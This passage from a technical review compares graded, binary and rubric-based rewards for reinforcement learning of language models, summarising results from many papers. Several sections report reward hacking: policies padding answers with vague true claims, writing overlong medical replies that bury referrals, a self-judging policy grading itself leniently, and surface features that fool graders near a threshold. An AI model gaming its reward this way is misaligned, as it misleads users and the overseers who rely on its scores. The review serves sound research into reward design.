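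However, the binary reward was a weak baseline. It may have required an exact match on an 11-point scale, and accepting any score within one point might have removed much of the graded reward's advantage. When people disagree about an image, the two rewards also favour different answers: the median human score under the graded reward, and the most common score under exact matching.

Ma and colleagues also trained judges to say which of two images was better, or that they were equally good. With only three possible answers, there are few near misses to grade, and the difference between graded and binary rewards almost disappeared. Judges trained with the graded reward identified the right preference 66.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for those trained with the binary reward.

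*VisualQuality-R1* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a graded reward to train a model that rates the technical quality of photographs. The model rates each photograph six times. A formula turns the ratings of two photographs into a probability that one looks better than the other, and the reward rises as that probability approaches the human preference.

Across eight test sets, ratings from Wu and colleagues' model had an average rank correlation of 0.777 with human opinion, compared with 0.766 for Q-Insight, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning. When both models also trained on a second set of photographs, the correlations were 0.791 and 0.759. Wu and colleagues describe their reward as a continuous version of Q-Insight's binary reward. But Q-Insight learns absolute scores rather than comparisons and must also name the type of distortion, so the improvement may have little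 to do with the graded reward.

### A graded reward on the wrong scale

A cutoff seems to have helped DPAD, a system described in *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). DPAD finds something in a picture from an indirect question, such as which part of a dog will be wet if it likes playing in the water. The policy also writes a caption for what it finds. A separate model, CLIP, measures how similar the caption is to the correct region and to the whole picture.

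The binary reward was 1 if the caption was more similar to the region than to the whole picture. One graded reward was the difference between the two similarities, and another was that difference multiplied by the similarity to the region. The table shows the average overlap with the correct region on the main test set, ReasonSeg.

| Reward for the caption | Overlap |
|---|---|
| None | 57.7 |
| Difference in similarity | 57.6 |
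| Difference × similarity to region | 58.4 |
| Binary | 60.8 |

The plain difference reward did worse than no caption reward on every test set, slightly on some and clearly on others, although the paper describes all three rewards as improvements.

The paper attributes the problem to numerical noise in the graded rewards, but their small size may matter more. The caption reward is added to several others for format and location, each worth 0 or 1. Typical similarities were about 0.26 for the region and 0.23 for the whole picture, so their difference was probably worth around 0.03. GRPO rescales only the total, so it doesn't correct the relative sizes of the parts. The graded reward would have had almost no effect in a group whose outputs differed in location reward, and would have mattered only when the other rewards were tied. Multiplying the difference by about 30 would have made the comparison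 fairer.

### Checking facts

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models to make fewer factual errors without becoming less useful. Their grader compares an answer with passages from web pages on the same subject. The reward is 0 if the grader finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

They compared this reward with VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and calculates the share that the web pages support. Both runs started from the model Qwen3-8B and used GRPO. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges the overall quality of answers.

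| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors more than VeriScore did and did little harm to overall quality, while VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeriScore lowered the score from 41.7 to 38.4, and the binary reward raised it to 43.0.

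A policy can improve its VeriScore without correcting any false claims. If six of an answer's ten claims are true, adding ten obvious truths raises the share of true claims from 60% to 80%. Chen and colleagues found that the policy learned to write vaguer, safer statements. Padding doesn't help under the binary reward because one false claim still fails the whole answer. It also doesn't help when code earns partial credit for passing tests, because the program can't add easy tests to the test suite.

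The two rewards also differ in what they check and how much retrieved text they use. VeriScore requires evidence for each claim, while the binary grader only checks for contradictions. The binary grader also gives full reward to "I don't know", which probably explains much of its lead on short questions, where the 8B model learned to decline 55% of questions in one test and 28% in another.

Chen and colleagues tested three more rewards. One turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5. It still reduced the quality of the answers, so making the score pass/fail wasn't enough to preserve quality. But that threshold lets up to half the claims in an answer go unsupported, and they didn't test one that required support for every claim. Another reward, the share of claims that nothing contradicted, led to accurate but less relevant answers.

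The most informative variant is close to a direct test of graded rewards, because it used the same model as the grader but asked it to rate an answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving a pass/fail verdict. The policy learned to write in styles that the grader rated highly, and the quality of its answers fell. In this case, the coarser reward seems to have protected against differences unrelated to accuracy.

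The protection was only partial, because when the penalty for drifting away from the original model was too weak, the policy learned to pass by writing very short answers with little information. With the right penalty, it cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

### Using a judge's confidence as the grade

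The probability that a judge assigns to "yes" can also serve as a graded reward. It measures the judge's confidence that an answer is correct, not how close the answer is to being correct. An answer that is far from correct can therefore still receive a moderate reward if the judge is uncertain about it.

Using the judge's probability of "yes" as the reward can still help by removing the randomness of sampling a verdict. If the probability is 0.7, sampling gives the output a reward of 1 in 70% of gradings and 0 in the rest. A constant reward of 0.7 has the same average without that variation. When the judge is nearly certain, the two rewards are almost identical.

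*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2025) compared pass/fail verdicts with probabilities as rewards, using school mathematics and college exam questions in many subjects. Two of the graders, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its verdicts, were given a reference answer written by an expert. A third grader used simple rules about words. The table shows the percentage of test answers that were correct after training with three reinforcement learning methods, with the binary reward first and the graded one second.

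| Grader and test | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rules, mathematics | 57.2 / 41.7 | 56.5 / 46.2 | 58.5 / 44.6 |
| Word rules, many subjects | 24.2 / 20.3 | 25.0 / 21.4 | 26.3 / 16.6 |
| 72B judge, mathematics | 62.7 / 62.3 | 61.6 / 61.2 | 61.6 / 62.4 |
| 72B judge, many subjects | 26.6 / 30.3 | 30.3 / 28.8 | 28.4 / 30.6 |
| 7B judge, mathematics | 62.5 / 62.2 | 62.0 / 61.3 | 63.0 / 62.9 |
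| 7B judge, many subjects | 27.3 / 31.2 | 29.1 / 29.0 | 28.1 / 30.0 |

With word-matching rules, policies trained on the graded reward scored lower than those trained on the binary reward in every comparison, by up to 15.5 points. One mathematics policy trained on the graded reward scored below the untrained model's 43.4. The graded reward measured how much the words in the answer overlapped with those in the reference, so a correct answer scored lower with every extra word. The binary rule only checked whether the answer contained the reference. These results therefore show that word overlap is a bad measure of correctness, but they are weak evidence about graded rewards in general.

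With the model judges, policies trained on graded and pass/fail rewards scored within a point of each other on mathematics. Su and colleagues think the judges were nearly certain of most verdicts there, which would make the two rewards almost the same. In the wider range of subjects, policies trained on graded rewards scored between 1.9 and 3.9 points higher with two of the training methods and slightly lower with REINFORCE++.

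A difference of nearly 4 points on 6,000 test questions is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen, but it could still come from chance variation in training, because each figure comes from a single run. The 72B model also graded the tests, so some policies were graded by the same model that had supplied training rewards based on its confidence. This is less worrying because its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

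### Grading within the pass and fail classes

A developer can also combine a reliable verdict with a less reliable score. HERO, a method from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), does this for mathematics. A rule-based checker passes or fails each answer. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM then scores the answers, and HERO rescales its scores to fill a narrow range around 0 for fails and another around 1 for passes. If each range extends 0.05 either way, rewards run from −0.05 to 0.05 for fails and from 0.95 to 1.05 for passes. The reward model affects the order and spacing of answers within each group, but it can't lift a fail above a pass.

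Limiting the reward model's influence made sense because it was worse than the checker at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the checker passed 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones, which gives a Youden index of 0.68. The reward model's highest Youden index at any of four thresholds was about 0.51.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with answers that were easy to check, hard to check, or a mixture of both. Each cell of the table gives the average score on four tests with easy-to-check answers, then the average on two with hard-to-check answers.

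| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in every row, and also with a second, weaker model. Tao and colleagues mention eight seeds, but these seem to be repeated answers from one trained model rather than repeated training runs. The reward model's results on all four easy tests are identical for the hard and mixed training problems, which suggests a copying error.

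Most of the gain came from grading the failing answers. Adding those grades raised the score from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easy tests, and from 62.2 to 68.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the hard ones. With programs, by contrast, partial credit for failures added nothing. A likely reason is that the checker fails many correct answers because of how they are written, and the reward model can rank those above the wrong ones, whereas a program that fails a valid test is wrong. But this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because HERO should then have gained most from training on problems that were hard to check. On the hard tests, it beat the checker by 9.2 points after training on problems that were easy to check and by only 2.3 after training on hard ones.

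HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Standard GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel out this weight. Yet adding the weight apparently raised the score on HardVerify-Math from 69.4 to 73.2. Either this version of GRPO leaves out the division, or the increase, which is only about ten of the test's 250 problems, is mostly chance.

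### When partial credit outweighs its bias

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analysed when a partial-credit reward is closer to the truth than a single verdict. Its policies follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". A judge model can either give one verdict on the whole response or check each requirement separately. With separate checks, the reward is the share of requirements that the judge marks as met.

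The analysis takes complete success as the goal, so a response that misses any requirement should get 0, and giving it partial credit biases the reward. But a single pass/fail verdict is noisy, and averaging several smaller judgements reduces the noise.

For a response that meets every requirement, partial credit is at least as accurate if the judge recognises a met requirement as reliably as it recognises a completely successful response. For a response that fails, partial credit is at least as accurate when

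(f′ + J′m)² + 1/(4K) ≤ f

Here f is the judge's false positive rate on whole responses, f′ and J′ are its false positive rate and Youden index on single requirements, and m is the share of the K requirements that the response meets. The squared term on the left is the bias, and 1/(4K) is the most that noise can add if the judge's errors are independent. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of a single verdict.

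Dash and colleagues estimated that f was 0.34, f′ was 0.28 and J′ was 0.59 for a judge with 20 billion parameters. With six requirements, the condition holds when m is at most 0.44, so partial credit is more accurate than a single verdict for failed responses that meet up to two requirements. A response that meets five would get about 0.77 on average, when the correct reward is 0. The squared error is around 0.6, compared with 0.34 for a single verdict. By this standard, partial credit is least accurate for near misses, though a user who would be happy with five requirements out of six wouldn't see the high reward as an error.

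The training results partly agree with the analysis. The table shows scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test that can be graded with fixed rules. The untrained model scored 73.9.

| Judge | One verdict | Share of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| 120 billion parameters | 85.6 | 85.0 |

Partial credit helped with the less accurate judge but made no meaningful difference with the more accurate one. Dash and colleagues tried several learning rates for each setting and reported the best run, so the figures are slightly inflated and small differences between them mean little.

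The size of the improvement is harder to explain. Measured against the fixed rules, the larger judge had a Youden index of only 0.26 on whole responses and 0.57 on single requirements. Its verdicts on whole responses should have been a much worse training signal, but they trained an equally good policy. Dash and colleagues suggest that this judge also considered whether a response made sense, which the rules ignore. Some of its apparent mistakes may have been reasonable objections.

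The policy also acted as its own judge. Unlike with an outside judge, it could raise its reward by judging more leniently instead of writing better. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1. With extra training on correctly labelled judgements and a penalty for marking requirements as met in failed responses, the score rose to 77.0.

### Do grades help when they track progress?

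Many of these results fit the explanation that graded rewards help when a higher grade means the output is closer to the goal. A grade based on distance from a human score has this property almost by definition. Word overlap doesn't, and neither does the share of claims that are true if a policy can raise it by padding its output.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Dash and colleagues kept partial credit and changed only the list of requirements. The policy scored higher when the listed items were closer to what the test would measure. With the smaller judge, it scored 75.1 on IFEval using lists written by the untrained policy, 82.4 using lists by a stronger model, and 85.9 using the true requirements. The order was the same with the larger judge.

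Several other results don't fit so well. Partial credit for programs was a poor guide when nothing passed, yet it sped up early learning. A judge's confidence beat its verdict in four of six comparisons on the wider range of subjects, even though confidence doesn't measure progress. The larger judge trained policies equally well with a single verdict as with partial credit, although its decisions on individual requirements matched the rules far better. Replacing HERO's reward model with one about ten times larger raised the score on the easy tests by 0.8 points but lowered it by 1.8 on HardVerify-Math, where a better grader should have been most useful.

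Reduced noise explains the gains from using a judge's confidence and the advantage of partial credit with the weaker judge. The scale of the reward may explain the DPAD result. Whether graded rewards help therefore depends on at least noise, reward scale and progress towards the goal, and few of these experiments varied only one of them.

The explanation is also easy to apply in hindsight, since anyone can say that a reward that trained a bad policy must have failed to track progress. A developer needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on how training turns out. The developer could have the policy revise each failed output several times and count how often a revision passes, which would extend the tests that Li and colleagues ran on failed programs. If outputs with high grades are no easier to repair than those with low grades, there is little reason to reward them more.

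## When a grader checks several criteria, must all of them be met?

A developer who grades outputs with a rubric has to decide whether doing well on one criterion can make up for failing another. Specialists in educational measurement call a rule *compensatory* if it can, and *conjunctive* if candidates have to pass every part. An exam with one pass mark for the total, such as an Angoff cut score, is compensatory. When the output is a program, a reward equal to the share of tests passed is compensatory, while a reward given only if every test passes is conjunctive.

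A compensatory rule can pass outputs that no expert would accept. In the chest pain rubric described earlier, an answer that meets all three positive criteria gets 5 points. If it also gives unsafe medication instructions, it loses 2 points but still passes if the threshold is 3.

A conjunctive rule, which requires every criterion to be met, can fail almost everyone. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes an exam in which 13 trainee surgeons performed at eight stations. Nine reached the pass mark for the total score, and nine also passed under a mixed rule that required both that mark and a pass in at least half the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight stations.

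### How errors multiply

If an output must meet every criterion to pass, each one gives the grader another chance to fail a good output by mistake. Suppose an output meets all five criteria, but the grader wrongly marks each one as failed 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the output fails about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). With ten criteria it would fail 40% of the time, and with thirty, 79%.

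Errors that occur together raise the overall error rate less. If the grader wrongly fails either all five criteria or none, the overall rate stays at 5%.

Figures in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a good grader's errors can be close to independent. The researchers trained a language model to grade answers to questions about images, using rubrics with about three criteria each. The trained grader scored 95.0% of the criteria correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have scored every criterion correctly for about 85% of answers, but it did so for 87.3%. Before training, the same model scored 71.7% of criteria correctly. With independent errors, it would have graded 35% of answers without a mistake, but the actual figure was 51.9%, so its errors were much more clustered.

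A developer could allow for these mistakes by requiring only four of the five criteria. In the example above, an output that meets all five would then pass 98% of the time. But if the grader also wrongly credits unmet criteria 5% of the time, an output that really misses one criterion would pass 82% of the time, compared with 4% if all five were required. The lower threshold therefore makes sense only if the developer can tolerate an output that misses any one of the five.

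Medical schools face the same problem. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) studied 147 students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam's scores were fairly reliable, with a reliability above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then estimated how well the overall pass/fail decision matched whether students truly met all three standards. Cohen's kappa was only 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

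The conjunctive rule wasn't the only reason kappa was low. Only seven students failed any exam, and kappa tends to be low when one verdict is so rare. It was also low for each exam separately. The school let students retake each exam twice, which makes false passes more likely because a student needs to be lucky only once per exam. Möltner and colleagues estimated that about half the students who fell short of the standards would eventually pass.

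### What one more criterion earns

The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the output meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. (If some weights are negative, the divisor includes only the positive ones.)

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this reward to train a model on medical and scientific questions. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer could therefore make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting one important and one optional criterion. They also had a judge model read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which did better overall.

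The formula determines how much the policy gains from improving on a criterion. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, the expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Its slope with respect to pᵢ is

wᵢ / Σ wᵢ

which doesn't depend on the other criteria. With equal weights, a correct decision about whether a patient needs an ambulance earns the same as a reminder to drink water. The reminder is much easier to learn.

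A *grouped conjunctive* reward divides the criteria into groups and pays for a group only if the output meets everything in it. If Wₖ is the total weight of group k, then

reward = Σ Wₖ × (product of the sᵢ in group k) / Σ Wₖ

If the policy meets the criteria independently of each other, the slope with respect to pᵢ is now

(Wₖ / Σ Wₖ) × (product of the other p's in the group)

Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria in two groups of five. Under the weighted sum, going from never meeting a criterion to always meeting it adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under the grouped reward, the gain depends on how often the policy meets the other four criteria in the group. It is 0.03 if the policy meets each of them half the time, and 0.33 if it meets each of them 90% of the time.

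### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, in groups of eight, on rubrics that mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. They tested it on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria. They measured *coverage*, the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria written by doctors and never used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

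With the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. For a medical question, these might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*. This names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group.

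| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall score for the original rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The row for the original criteria is the most useful control because its runs kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria counted. Those runs recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the worst of the three runs scored 31.9 and the best weighted-sum run scored 28.4.

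Other changes to the weighted sum helped much less. Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria didn't raise appropriateness at all.

ProRubric still left the policy 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The reward adds the groups together, so a policy can earn more by adding material that completes another group. The policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

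The judges in all these tests were language models. The main one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with doctors' ratings nearly as well as doctors agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but did worse on complex responses. Two other judge models also ranked the untrained model first, ProRubric second and the weighted sum last. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction because it varied between judges. The weighted sum lowered the score by 28 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 according to GPT-5.6-luna and 8 according to Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the judge used in training.

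Before any training, the researchers also edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the rewards changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100. It had almost no effect on the grouped reward, as one would expect from the formula for the slope.

Deleting the answer's key advice, however, lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points, the grouped reward by 0.8 and ProRubric's reward by 2.2. Just paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about 1 point. A conjunctive rule should lower the reward substantially when advice is missing, but only if the group would otherwise pass. If an answer already fails a group for another reason, deleting the key advice doesn't lower that group's reward further, and this may have been true of many of the untrained model's answers.

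### Does it help to require everything?

The last three rows of the table make it doubtful that strictness itself helped. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall score from 1 to 10, which doesn't require every criterion to be met. The researchers don't claim that requiring all criteria to be met is better. None of the successful versions rewards each small criterion separately.

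Putting all the criteria into one group also meant that in about two-thirds of the sampled groups of outputs, every output received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. This may explain why coverage was lower than with several groups of criteria.

The wording of the rubric mattered almost as much as the grouping. The researchers added one heavily weighted criterion to the weighted sum, which checked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, although the new criterion closely resembled what the doctors' criteria test. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

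The results in other subjects were less clear. On a different measure of appropriateness, training with a weighted sum made answers worse in science and dialogue but considerably better in writing. Regrouping the original criteria helped in dialogue but did little in science, where the criteria required steps in a derivation, and a policy can't satisfy those by mentioning a term.

A strict reward, given only when all the criteria are met, has a stronger case in tasks where every instruction counts. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compares three rewards for following instructions. A policy scored 58.1 after training with the strict reward, 53.6 with the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with the average of the two. The paper suggests that the strict reward did best partly because instruction-following tests also require every criterion to be met.

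It also suggests that the share of criteria met is noisier because the grader may misjudge individual criteria. This is less convincing, since a verdict that requires every criterion to be met contains the same errors if it is based on the same judgements, and one mistake can overturn it. Dash and colleagues found that partial credit beat a single verdict only with the weaker judge, but their experiments don't settle the point. Their judge reached the single verdict in a separate reading of the whole response, so it didn't have to get every criterion right.

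### Requiring only the essential criteria

A mixed rule can require some criteria and let the rest compensate for each other. Yu and colleagues divide each rubric into essential criteria, such as the correct final answer, and additional ones, such as details that support it. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 is a failure, and a score from 0.5 up to but not including 1 is partly met. The reward is zero if

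- the output fails any essential criterion, or
- it only partly meets two or more essential criteria.

Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of all the scores. Good supporting details can therefore raise the reward only when the answer is correct.

Whether an output passes the gate depends partly on the other outputs in its group, because Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gate. Suppose a group's raw scores on each of two essential criteria range from 0.91 to 0.99. If the cutoff used for rescaling is 0.5, the formula stretches this range to 0.5 to 1. An output that scored 0.97 on both criteria then gets 0.875 on both, which counts as partly meeting two essential criteria, so its reward is zero. Rescaling helps to separate outputs with similar scores, but applying the gate to the raw scores would be safer if the essential criteria are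 meant to be a fixed standard.

Yu and colleagues trained a model on three sets of visual questions and compared their system with a reward for the final answer alone. Their system's average over 15 benchmarks was higher by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points. These gains come from the whole system, which combined the gate with a new grader and the rescaling. They never removed only the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

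Their ablations tested the grader instead. For criteria with a definite answer, a language model extracts the value from the output without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. When a language model judged these criteria directly, accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed, but the false positive rate rose from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never stated a conclusion, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to fool the grader. Such errors matter more for essential criteria, because one false positive can make an answer eligible for all the other points.

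*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives partial credit. Its reward is the share of required criteria that the output meets, plus credit for bonus criteria and minus a penalty for violations. Bonus credit doesn't depend on meeting every requirement, so it can make up for a missing one. In the paper's instruction-following experiment, every criterion was required, so the reward was the share met.

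Gunjal and colleagues found that training on the essential criteria alone, though simpler, lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. HealthBench gives credit for many details, so it may favour a longer rubric. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score to 38.8%, which gives little support to their choice of weights.

A developer can use a grader's error rate to estimate how many essential criteria it can handle. If the grader wrongly fails each criterion 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, two essential criteria will cause nearly 10% of good outputs to fail. At a 1% error rate, it takes ten criteria to fail that many. This is a reason to keep the list of essential criteria short and to use the most reliable checks for them.

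### Should every criterion be a yes or no?

A gate needs a cutoff for each essential criterion, but the other criteria can keep their scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested the effect of turning every criterion's score into a yes or no before adding them up. Their judge models scored each criterion by how much more probable "yes" was than "no". The binary version counted any score of zero or above as a yes.

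The main measure was the share of groups that the reward ranked correctly. A ranking is correct if every output that truly meets more criteria gets a strictly higher reward than every output that meets fewer.

| Judge | Original scores | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.30% | 31.41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.89% | 62.83% |

Much of this fall may come from ties, which count as errors. Suppose one output meets four criteria and another meets three, and the judge wrongly fails one of the first output's criteria. Both then score 3, so the whole group counts as wrong. The original scores would rarely tie. Another measure, based only on whether the top-ranked output was truly the best, gave partial credit for ties at the top. On that measure, Qwen3.6-27B fell only from 96.16% to 95.04%, though Mistral-7B still fell from 87.05% to 68.07%.

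A tie does less harm in GRPO than a reversed ranking. Two tied outputs get the same advantage, so the update misses a real difference between them but doesn't favour the worse one.

Keeping the scores creates another problem, which Fan and colleagues call *reward gain imbalance*. A criterion's *gain* is the average score of outputs that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If a judge is much more confident about spelling than about the strength of an argument, spelling has a larger gain and more influence on the total, even when the two have equal weights.

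Giving every criterion the same gain reduced Mistral-7B's share of correct rankings from 75.30% to 70.26%, even with the true labels available. A criterion with a small gain has to be scaled up a lot, which also magnifies its noise. Fan and colleagues did better by clipping extreme scores so that one very confident judgement couldn't outweigh several others, which raised the share to 77.22%.

Fan and colleagues also used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, and ran each method three times. On a separate writing test, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training with the original scores, 48.5 with the judge's probabilities of "yes", and 52.2 with clipped scores. The probabilities trained a better policy than the original scores even though they ranked outputs no better overall, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward will train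 a policy. They didn't train a policy with the yes-or-no version, and its poor rankings don't show that it would have done worse.

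## How do grading errors near the cutoff shape what a policy learns?

Small grading errors change the verdict only when an output's correct score is near the pass threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, scoring an output 0.04 too high makes no difference when it deserves 0.50 or 0.90, but can pass one that deserves 0.68. Random wrong verdicts mostly slow training down, but if they follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce, they can stop the policy from improving or even ruin it.

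### Why errors gather at the cutoff

As an invented example, suppose the pass threshold is 0.7 and a grader's score is the output's true quality plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. An output of quality 0.60 passes only if the noise adds at least 0.10, which happens 2% of the time. An output of quality 0.68 passes 34% of the time, and one of quality 0.72 passes 66% of the time.

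With an exact grader, the reward would jump from 0 to 1 when true quality reached 0.7. With noise, the average reward climbs gradually as true quality rises from about 0.6 to 0.8, and nearly all the wrong verdicts fall in that range. If true quality were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the grader would misjudge about 4% of outputs, and almost four-fifths of those would lie within 0.05 of the threshold.

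The ramp has some benefits for training. An exact threshold gives no reward to an output of quality 0.60 or 0.68, whereas the noisy one rewards the 0.68 output more often than the 0.60 output. The noisy threshold also rewards outputs well above the cutoff more often than those just above it, since an output at 0.72 fails a third of the time and one at 0.80 fails only 2% of the time.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, deliberately created a ramp like this, but with a cutoff on response length rather than score. They used GRPO to train a model on competitive programming problems. At first, a correct program earned its reward only if the whole response fitted within 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then drew the limit at random between 60,000 and 90,000, so a correct 75,000-token response earned the reward half the time.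 The policy became more accurate for the same average response length.

This is only an analogy for a noisy grader, because the random limit never rewarded a wrong program. The random limit was also shorter on average than the fixed one, which may explain some of the improvement.

### A bias that pays most just below the cut

Suppose the grader also adds 0.04 to the score of any output with a certain surface feature, such as a confident closing sentence. The table continues the example.

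| True quality | Passes without the feature | Passes with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Adding a confident closing sentence helps most just below the threshold, where it nearly doubles the chance of passing. At 0.50 it has almost no effect. A policy whose outputs are mostly very poor or mostly excellent would therefore get little reward for learning to add one, while a policy that has improved to just below the threshold would get a lot. The sentence also earns exactly as much reward as a real improvement of 0.04, and is probably easier to learn.

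GRPO flattens the peak somewhat, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of outputs of equal quality, half of them with the feature, the average advantages of the two halves differ by 0.62 when the quality is 0.68. They still differ by 0.36 when it is 0.60, because passes are rare there and each one counts for more.

If the raw score were the reward, the difference would be 0.74 at every level of quality. The incentive to learn the feature therefore exists without a threshold. Adding one removes the incentive far from the cutoff and leaves most of it nearby.

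### How errors shrink the learning signal

The standard theory of grading errors ignores distance from the threshold. It assumes that every good output passes at the true positive rate (TPR) and every bad one at the false positive rate (FPR). Let t be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Since J is TPR − FPR, the output's expected reward is

FPR + J × t

If a share g of the group is good, the group's expected mean reward is FPR + J × g. Subtracting that mean gives

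J × (t − g)

A perfect grader would give an advantage of t − g. The false positive rate cancels out, and the errors multiply every advantage by J. A grader with a J of 0.5 pushes the policy in the right direction on average, but half as strongly. Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact when the training program only subtracts the mean, as Dr. GRPO does. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor because errors change how much the rewards vary.

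The assumption behind this result fails close to a threshold. In the illustration, the grader's J is 0.95 when good outputs have a quality of 0.80 and bad ones 0.60, but it drops to 0.31 when those qualities are 0.72 and 0.68. A measured J is an average over the outputs the policy was writing at the time, and it falls if those outputs cluster near the threshold.

### Testing the theory with random errors

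Rad and colleagues used this result to predict the course of a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a bad output, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplest model, p changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

The squared term is largest when p is one half, because the policy learns by comparing good outputs with bad ones. If J is above zero, p keeps falling until no bad outputs are left. Rad and colleagues conclude that, in that case, random errors affect only how long this takes.

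They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Tests checked each program, and the experimenters flipped some of the verdicts at random. The policy trained on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps in groups of eight. The table shows how many of 594 other problems it solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
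|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
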